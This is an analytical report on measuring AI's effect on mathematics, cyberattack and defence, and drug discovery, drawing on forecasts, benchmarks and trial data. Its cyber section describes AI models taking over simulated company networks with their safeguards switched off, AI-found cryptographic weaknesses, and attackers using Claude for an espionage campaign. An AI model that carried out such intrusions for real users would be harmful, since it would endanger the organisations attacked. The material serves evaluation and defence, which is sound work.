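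The low forecasts for 2027 will still count as correct. Under the panel's rules, a problem is solved when the Clay Institute says it is, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so no proof from 2026 can qualify before 2028. Mayland noticed this rule and put the chance for 2027 close to zero.

The 2030 forecasts will probably look worse. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the institute accepts an AI-assisted solution by the end of 2030, the median expert's 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36.

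The Clay rule explains only some of the pessimism. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected the panel's reasons, and many were about the mathematics. Sceptics pointed out that a Millennium problem can take a whole career, compared with an afternoon for Olympiad problems, and that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Some thought that current models could only recombine known techniques, and some saw little money in the problems. Optimists cited rapid gains in test scores and the fact that proofs can be checked.

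The optimists' argument about checking has held up best. The record of one Millennium Prize problem solved in 25 years misled people because it reflected the pace of human mathematicians. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes and had a solution within 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, their combined work was about 880,000 hours, or a century for one agent working continuously.

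Mayland's biggest reason for a high forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Many sceptics ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company produced the solution 20 months later. Trusting executives is still a bad general rule, because only one of the five prominent AI predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026 came true.

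Another forecast was just as cautious. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when AI will solve a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 by June 2026, while AI was solving its first famous problem. Only 17 people had answered, and the question is stricter than the panel's because it requires independence and peer review.

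Forecasters didn't fully adjust even after the Navier–Stokes result. Williams reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's best forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. He also reports that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted Riemann proof might come in 2050. Events with a 10% chance do happen, but nearly all of these errors underestimated the pace of progress.

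### Has AI transformed mathematics?

Whether AI has halved the labour or cost of a finished result in mathematics depends on what counts as finished.

If a checked proof is enough, some steps have probably passed the threshold already. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put OpenAI's 166-page argument into Lean, whereas the AI took 17. The estimate multiplies a rule of thumb for textbooks, 40 hours a page, by a guess that research papers are 20 times harder. The 17 hours are elapsed time, not labour or cost. Still, the human figure would be 6,640 hours even without the factor of 20, so it seems safe to conclude that the AI saved people a lot of work.

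Proofs of famous problems are poor evidence of how well AI does on the average problem, because companies announce their successes and seldom their failures. To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026 and gave each of five AIs up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. If Astra used its full budget, each solution cost about $10,000. With so few successes, its true rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%, but repeating a test like this every few months would give a much better indicator than a list of announced successes.

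It also isn't always clear how much of the change is due to AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Experts are still checking it. If it is correct, people would have solved the problem at about the same time without AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI models produced the Navier–Stokes paper together, and a dispute over credit continues.

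Many mathematicians object to counting solved problems at all. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies' race to use famous problems as benchmarks harms the field. This is another case of Goodhart's law, since a famous problem used to be a good measure because people could rarely solve one without learning something new and general.

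The Riemann proof shows how far proof can be separated from understanding. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument isn't a proof if it gives people no insight.

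That seems too strong, since we now know that the hypothesis is true and can rely on everything that follows from it. But it's a fair objection to counting only theorems as output. Human experts have already unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), so AI proofs needn't stay opaque. A better measure would count results that other mathematicians have explained, refereed and reused, along with the hours this took. In his 2026 lecture, which McBurnett also quotes, Tao calls for more emphasis on this work of digesting proofs. If AI produces many more proofs but people must still digest each one, labour per understood result could fall slowly.

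The use of AI in mathematics has spread. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). But a disclosure could cover anything from polishing the English to finding the main idea, and the share can rise just because more authors admit to using AI.

Neither employment data nor prediction markets gave usable warning. The whole run of proofs took six months, less than one academic hiring season, and job statistics often group mathematicians with programmers, who greatly outnumber them. Universities also pay mathematicians to teach, so posts could survive even if the labour needed for a proof collapsed. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave low odds that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge announced that it had.

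## Which measures move first in cyber operations?

AI can use its skills in mathematics and programming to look for weaknesses in encryption and software. Scores on hacking tests and the number of security flaws that researchers find with AI have both risen sharply. Records of attacks, losses and insurance prices have so far shown much less effect. Progress is harder to measure here than in mathematics because attackers hide what they do and victims often don't report attacks.

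### What attackers and defenders produce

An attacker's finished output is a successful intrusion, such as one that steals a set of files. By the working definition, AI would transform attack if it halved the labour or cost per successful intrusion against targets of similar difficulty. Halving the labour or cost per attempt would not be enough if the success rate also fell. For example, if an attempt takes 50 hours instead of 100, but better defences cut the success rate from 10% to 5%, each success still takes 1,000 hours.

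The output of defence is harder to define because its real product is the absence of intrusions. The most practical unit to count is probably a flaw that defenders have found, confirmed and repaired on the computers people use. AI could transform attack or defence alone, or it could transform both and leave the damage about the same.

### Hacking tests and simulated networks

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took control of their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best model could take control only of a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones.

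Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median cost of a successful run as $429 over 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and $168 over 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, a 61% fall in cost. To estimate the labour saved from this, we would need to know how long human experts take on the same network.

The result probably overstates what the models could do to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

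AISI also estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Progress was faster than even the second estimate. At that pace, models would have needed about 23 months to get from 16-minute to eight-hour tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's eight-hour tasks within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release.

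This test is now too easy for the best models. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and if AISI lifts its limit on how much text a model can process, success rates are too high to calculate a task length. AISI made the February estimate internally, and two new models had exceeded it by the time it became public.

The security company Irregular tests AI on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty are a poor guide to which challenges AI will solve next.

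Test results can give some advance warning because most attackers can't use the best models freely. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in AISI's 2025 tests. Later tests found a narrower gap. If the older lag still held, an open-weight model would be able to complete The Last Ones between October 2026 and February 2027. But AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent gains.

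### More flaws, or more searching?

Security researchers and software companies register newly found flaws in a public list known as CVE. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counts 57,883 new entries in the first eight months of 2026. Over the same period, catalogues listed 674 flaws as exploited, meaning attackers had used them. These figures don't show what share of new flaws is exploited, because many exploited flaws are years old. The CVE programme has let more organisations issue entries, so the number of new entries would have grown even without AI.

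Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. That is plausible, but a count of flaws also depends on how hard people look for them.

In a hypothetical software industry, researchers spend 10,000 hours searching for flaws one year and confirm 1,000. The next year they add AI agents. Total search time rises tenfold to 100,000 hours, and confirmed flaws rise fourfold to 4,000. Each flaw now takes 25 hours to find instead of 10, so each hour of searching yields 60% fewer flaws, even though a headline about the fourfold rise would make the software seem much less safe. The easy flaws may be running out, which would be good news, or the agents may be wasting much of their time.

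Suppose people still work 10,000 of those hours and agents work the other 90,000. Human labour per flaw then falls from 10 hours to 2.5, well past the halving threshold, even though the yield per hour has dropped. If a human hour costs $100 and an agent hour costs $2, the cost per flaw falls from $1,000 to $295.

So the right denominator depends on the question. Dividing by total search effort helps to show whether flaws are getting scarcer, and dividing by human labour or cost shows whether AI has transformed the search. Public counts of flaws don't include search effort, labour or cost.

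### From publication to first attack

The time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation has shrunk, but most of the change came too early for AI to be the likely cause. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects figures from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, which measures from the release of a patch. The gap was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023, when AI models were still poor at hacking. It was −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, before there was a patch.

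A few unusual cases can dominate the average time from patch to exploitation. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and one flaw 65 days before it, the average is −2 days, even though defenders had five days to apply the patch in nine of the ten cases. Recent figures can also change, and Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that its numbers may shift as people discover past incidents.

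The measured time to exploitation depends even more on which flaws are counted. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports on 43 serious flaws that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation began three days after disclosure on average, and within a week for 71% of the flaws. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, looked at 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws and found a median of 272 days. Only 23% reached the catalogue within a week.

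These results may conflict less than they seem to. Anyone who follows new flaws for a short time sees only the fast attacks. In Heaton's data, 505 flaws had a confirmed attack within 30 days of publication, and 388 of those (77%) had one within the first week, which is close to Rapid7's share. To detect an effect of AI, researchers should follow all the flaws published in each month for the same length of time and see whether the share that attackers use grows from month to month.

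### AI's share of attacks, and the damage

Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked that quarter, though people still chose the targets and goals. Christiaan Beek, who runs Rapid7's intelligence work, sees a "real explosion" in AI-driven discovery of flaws but says exploitation "hasn't materialized". His assessment carries some weight because Rapid7 sells protection and would gain more from raising alarm. But the 8% is a share of reports, not of attacks, and the true share could well be higher because investigators who examine a victim's computers often can't tell whether a person or an AI was in control.

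In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that Google had stopped the plan before the group could use the exploit widely. The Next Web concludes that criminals now use AI this way "at scale", but a single foiled plan is not enough evidence for that.

Organisations are still slow to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, taking a median of 87 days, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, as reported by Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Time to repair is a good measure of defence because it tracks completed work, but it can make defence look better than it is if the calculation leaves out unrepaired flaws.

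Insurance prices should reflect risk, since insurers lose money when they underestimate it. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reports that American cyber insurance was still getting cheaper in September while loss ratios, which are claims as a share of premiums, were rising. A month later, Insurance Journal described the same pattern in the title *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026). Competition between insurers may explain much of it. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that commercial insurance prices of all kinds had fallen for nine quarters in a row. Loss ratios are also ambiguous, because lower premiums raise them even if claims stay the same. A 10% fall in premiums would then raise a ratio of 50% to about 56%.

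| Measure | Publisher | Delay | Main bias | Clear effect of AI by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | AISI, Irregular | Weeks to months | No human defenders, and tests soon become too easy | Yes |
| Newly found flaws | CVE, through Zero Day Clock | Days to weeks | More searching and wider registration | Probably |
| Time to first attack | Rapid7, Mandiant | A month or more | Short follow-up misses slow attacks | Hard to separate from the older trend |
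| Share of attack reports involving AI | Rapid7 | About a month after the quarter | Investigators can't always detect AI | Yes, but small |
| Time to repair | Moody's | Occasional reports | May leave out unrepaired flaws | No |
| Reported losses | FBI | Months after the year ends | Includes fraud, and many victims don't report | Unknown |
| Insurance prices | Marsh, an insurance broker | About three weeks after the quarter | Competition between insurers | No |

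None of these measures tracks labour per successful intrusion or repaired flaw, so we can't yet say whether AI has transformed attack or defence. AI has probably halved the cost of some kinds of search for flaws.

### What came before three major cases?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could estimate AI's share of the work because, unlike the victims, it had records of what the attackers asked Claude to do. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic noticed it in September.

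Ability tests gave little sign that such a campaign was possible. AISI later estimated that even Sonnet 4.5, released that September, could reliably complete only tasks of about 16 minutes. But attackers can split a campaign into short tasks and intervene between them, so task length understates what people and AI can do together. A better warning came in August, when Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data and extort money from several organisations.

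The second case is HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found a much faster attack in 60 hours. The attack cost about $100,000 to find and roughly halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys. The expected work to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK was not yet in use, so no real data was at risk.

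The attack is strong evidence of ability, but comparing 60 hours with two years would be misleading, because the reviewers weren't searching full time and the 60 hours don't include failed attempts on other methods.

Two public signs came before the attack on HAWK. The first was Anthropic's April launch of Mythos Preview, which could already find programming errors in cryptographic software, though these are mistakes in applying a method rather than weaknesses in the method itself. The second was OpenAI's unit distance result of 20 May. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, at most six weeks after OpenAI's result, but the public did not learn of it until 28 July. Anthropic and its academic partners introduced CryptanalysisBench, a test of codebreaking, only when the attack was made public.

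Even an earlier test might have missed this ability if the tester had stopped after the first runs. When Anthropic tried Mythos Preview on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, the first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. The model succeeded only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to look for new ideas.

Most details of the third case are still secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, these weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research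 presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) notes that nobody has made public which methods are affected, or whether they are completely broken or only weaker than expected. People have speculated about these missing details. Johnson also distinguishes this finding from an earlier paper in which Anthropic described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods.

The attack on HAWK, made public 130 days before the statement, was the obvious public warning. But we can't calculate a true lead time because the companies are withholding exactly when they discovered the weaknesses. They may have found the first one soon after the HAWK attack became public, or even before. The first direct sign came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency publicly urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards.

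Both companies now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Switching early takes money and engineers' time, so these plans may be better evidence of how concerned the companies are than their public reassurances.

### Secrecy, sales and the defenders' head start

The public learned of all three cases from AI companies, which largely chose when to disclose them. Secrecy is often justified, because publishing an attack before anyone can fix the weakness would help criminals. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how early a signal came.

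A company could partly solve this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding on the day it makes it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but the company can later use it to prove that the document existed by that day. To hide whether it had found anything, the company could publish a fingerprint every month regardless.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell AI or security products, so they may benefit from the alarm even if they are right. AISI sells nothing, but it relies on developers for early access to models.

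The same letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), describes a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that have built up over years. This seems plausible in cryptography. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, argues that AI has become good at codebreaking at nearly the best possible time, because the internet's older cryptographic methods are already being replaced and some of the new ones are still being chosen. HAWK fits this argument well, because NIST's competition is meant to find weaknesses in a method before anyone depends on it.

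Someone still has to check what AI finds. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. The AES result was much harder to verify. Mythos Preview found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

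In ordinary software, defenders have less of an advantage. Attackers often exploit a new flaw within days, while a typical repair takes nearly three months. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders mainly if they find and repair flaws before attackers learn about them.

The overlap between independent searches would help show whether defenders are getting ahead. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, a second finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 40% of all the flaws in the program. That implies a total of about 200, of which about 60 remain undiscovered. The true total would be higher if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. A large overlap suggests that few flaws remain, but also that an attacker with similar AI could find the same ones. Two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography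 within a few months, which is a reason to expect that others will too.

### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

Losses are closer to what people care about than test scores are, but they show up much later. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what losses cybercrime victims would report to the FBI if AI progressed slowly or rapidly until 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers. The last column of the table assumes that reported losses keep growing at about 27% a year, the average rate at which they rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

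| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Growth since 2022 continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

If losses keep growing at their recent rate of 27% a year, by 2031 they will exceed the experts' median forecast for rapid AI progress, which implies growth of about 22% a year. The experts may be right that growth will slow, since few trends continue at 27% a year for long. They also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more if AI progress is rapid. But losses of $70 billion in 2031 would, on their own, be weak evidence that AI had transformed cyberattacks.

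Losses and hacking tests also measure different things. Many panel members expected AI to increase losses through deepfakes and personalised messages, which deceive people without breaking into a network. So fraud could soar while scores on AISI's tests stalled, or those scores could rise for years with little effect on the FBI's total for losses.

The survey closed before the HAWK attack, the Zero Energy results and the joint statement became public. The FBI's total for 2026 won't be known until 2027, and the two scenarios differ by only $6 billion that year, about one year's growth in losses on the existing trend. The panel could learn sooner by also forecasting the cost of a successful run on a simulated network with active defenders, or the share of newly published flaws that attackers use within 30 days.

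## Why does drug discovery show change late, and what could show it sooner?

A new medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients, whereas a model can finish a hacking test in a day or two. Companies that use AI say it has greatly sped up early research, which normally takes the first few years. But most of the time and money go into later stages, when doctors test drugs in people, so even a large improvement in early research could take a decade to affect the number of new medicines.

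### From target to approval

Drug developers start by choosing a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. They then look for a molecule that acts on it, and refine that molecule until they have a candidate worth testing in animals and people. The table's trial figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Typical duration | Share that move on | What AI has changed |
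|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate and testing it in animals | 5 to 6 years | About 35% | Much faster, by companies' own accounts |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | More candidates seem to pass |
| Phase 2: first signs of whether the drug works, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear change |
| Phase 3: comparison with the alternatives, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Too few results to tell |
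| Review by the regulator | About a year | – | No clear change |

Multiplying the FDA's three rates gives a 6% to 7% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 gets through all three phases. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023), the source of the 35%, puts the chance of approval higher, at 9% to 14%. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of under 5%. Wellcome puts the average cost of a new drug at about $2.5 billion, including the cost of drugs that failed.

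AI has changed the early stages most because they offer plentiful data and fast, cheap feedback (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). A laboratory can quickly measure whether a molecule binds to a protein. But finding out whether it helps people with a slowly progressing brain disease takes years, and more computing power can't speed up the disease.

### How much time can faster research save?

Suppose a drug takes 4.5 years of early research, one year of laboratory and animal tests, one year in Phase 1, two in Phase 2, three in Phase 3 and one under review. The total is 12.5 years. If AI halves the time spent on early research, the total falls by 18%, to 10.25 years.

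Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, says it typically needs 13 months to produce a drug candidate, compared with the usual 4.5 years. Even a perfect candidate would then need eight years of testing and review, so the whole path would still take about nine years.

Delays elsewhere can cancel part of the time AI saves. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a health-data company, finds that the intervals between trials grew by three months in 2025. If both intervals between the three phases grew that much, the extra six months would cancel more than a fifth of the 2.25 years that AI saved.

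### Speed, compounds and the number of candidates

The time needed to find a candidate is the earliest measure, about eight years ahead of approval in this example, but it has already been misleading once. According to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, in January 2020 DSP-1181 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner had needed less than 12 months of exploratory research. The partner abandoned the drug two years later because it failed to meet the criteria of its Phase 1 study.

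The reported times are also company claims that nobody has audited across firms, and the disowned materials-science paper shows how far an unchecked result can spread. A company can finish sooner by putting more chemists on a project, which saves no labour. The number of compounds that chemists make and test for each candidate would better indicate whether AI's suggestions are good. To interpret that number, researchers would need the same count for similar projects without AI and for projects that never produced a candidate.

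Counts of candidates in trials vary widely by source. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm, reports 117 across 63 companies as of December 2025. IntuitionLabs cites a tracker that found more than 173 in early 2026, about seven times the roughly two dozen it gave for late 2023. The tracker may have compared two different things, because two dozen is the number that had *completed* Phase 1 by then. Another analysis found 67 AI-discovered drugs in trials at the end of 2023, and growth from that starting point is only about 2.6-fold.

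Investment is an even weaker sign of results. Primack and Rychlewski report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. By one estimate, Isomorphic Labs alone raised 87% of the disclosed venture money in the first half of 2026, but at the end of July it had not yet named a drug for human trials.

### Which drugs did AI discover?

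No regulator defines an "AI-discovered" drug, and companies apply the label to very different uses of AI. In the programmes IQVIA examined, AI had most often designed a molecule for a known target. Less often it had found the target, and in a handful of cases it had done both.

Other cases are harder to classify. The American company Recursion is testing REC-4881 for a disease that causes precancerous growths in the bowel. The idea of using this kind of drug for the disease came from AI, but Recursion licensed the molecule from another company, according to PharmaVoice. Moderna and Merck use AI to choose tumour targets for each cancer patient, which Primack and Rychlewski see more as making decisions for individual patients than as drug development.

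Even the drug closest to approval, zasocitinib, has a disputed label. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

A loose label also lets companies claim successes and disown failures. After DSP-1181 failed, Exscientia's chief executive said the company's job had only been to design the molecule. To avoid this, trackers could record before each drug's first trial what AI did for it, and never change the entry.

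### Do these drugs succeed more often?

The best-known success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the historical average, and about 40% passed Phase 2. The Phase 1 figure is based on 21 successes among 24 molecules, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*. Its 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 97%, so even the low end is just above the historical range of 40% to 65%.

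The Phase 2 figure is much weaker. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same 40% from the data company PitchBook, which noted that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. PitchBook saw an improvement because it compared the 40% with an industry average of 29%, while Jayatunga and colleagues saw none because they compared it with a historical average of about 40%.

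A newer comparison, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), uses a better baseline. It compares AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, a substantially higher rate than the other programmes. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few programmes had finished Phase 3 to compare. The sample is small because IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI. That check may also explain why the Phase 1 rate is lower than the earlier one.

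Haque and Sai-Palm counted 60 of the 117 drugs as having completed Phase 1 and eight as having completed Phase 2. Most of the others had not yet got that far, so the 6.8% that had completed Phase 2 is not a success rate.

Results may differ between the phases because each tests something different. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests the idea that acting on the target will help patients. AI seems to be good at designing well-behaved molecules. Another possible explanation is that AI companies choose easier problems. According to a review led by Andreas Bender, most of their programmes involve familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair test would compare AI and conventional drugs aimed at the same targets.

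### How many trials would settle it?

Suppose AI really has raised the Phase 2 success rate from a known norm of 29% to 40%. Researchers want at most a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of completed trials they need is approximately

*n* = (1.96√(0.29 × 0.71) + 0.84√(0.40 × 0.60))² / (0.40 − 0.29)² ≈ 140

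Eight drugs had completed Phase 2 by December 2025. If 20 more finish every year, the total will reach 140 in the middle of 2032. If researchers have to estimate the norm from a comparison group, they need about 290 trials in each group.

Transforming the sector would take more than small gains in Phase 2, and a bigger effect would show much sooner. If AI doubled the success rate from 29% to about 60%, around 18 trials would be enough to detect it. The present data can't rule out a doubling, since even with a true success rate of 60%, ten trials would produce four or fewer successes about 17% of the time. But another 20 or 30 results at the ordinary rate would make a doubling very unlikely.

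These calculations assume independent trials and complete reporting. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that a substantial part of Jayatunga and colleagues' outcome data came from company disclosures. If companies announce successes promptly but don't disclose failures, a larger sample would make the estimate look more precise without correcting its bias.

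### Rentosertib and the drugs that failed

Insilico's rentosertib is the clearest test of AI discovery so far, because AI helped both to find the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says it went from target discovery to Phase 1 in under 30 months.

In Phase 2a, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo. The confidence interval for the rise was wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 ml, because each group had only about 18 people. The trial mainly tested safety, and those results were mixed. Seven patients stopped because of liver problems, though four of them were also taking an older drug for the disease.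 In the high-dose group, 67% completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial on 7 July. The company reported in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that treatment had begun on 9 September. The trial is to treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks, so its full results can't arrive before late 2027 even if everyone enrols at once. A success would show that AI can help find a useful drug, but one drug is too little evidence to tell whether AI has changed the odds that a drug candidate succeeds.

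Like rentosertib, GB-0895, an AI-engineered antibody for severe asthma, is in Phase 3. Generate:Biomedicines began a trial of it in December 2025, and the drug's two Phase 3 trials should enrol about 1,600 patients.

Earlier promising results have not lasted. In Phase 2, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on a high dose of Recursion's REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, compared with 28% on placebo. Recursion dropped REC-994 and two other drugs in May 2025, and *AI in Drug Discovery* describes REC-994's efficacy as limited. In August 2025, Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment in Phase 1.

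Other AI-discovered drugs seem to have failed because the biological ideas behind them were wrong. BenevolentAI's eczema cream BEN-2293 was safe in a trial of 91 adults but did not reduce itching or inflammation. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS missed its main goal, and a blood marker that should have fallen went up.

### Approvals and sales

The number of new drugs per dollar of research has been falling for decades. Researchers call this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" backwards, because computer chips improved exponentially over the same period. To reverse the decline, AI would have to do more than earlier advances did. Shaywitz notes that genomics, high-throughput testing and other important advances did not noticeably improve the industry's overall productivity.

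The long decline can also hide part of AI's effect. Suppose the cost per approved drug would rise by 8% a year without AI, or 47% over five years. If AI cut the cost in year five to half of what it would otherwise have been, it would be only 27% lower than at the start. The sector would miss the working definition of transformation even though AI had made a very large difference.

The trend has not visibly changed so far. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, but development took as long as at any time in the past decade. Success rates across the industry were unchanged from the year before.

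As of mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. This is only weak evidence against AI in drug discovery, because few such drugs are in development. IntuitionLabs notes that they were about 1% of drugs in clinical development in Jayatunga and colleagues' count. The US had 53 drug launches in 2025, so if AI-discovered drugs also made up 1% of launches, one would arrive roughly every two years. The first approval could come from an early-2027 decision on zasocitinib, but it would mostly reflect research done many years ago.

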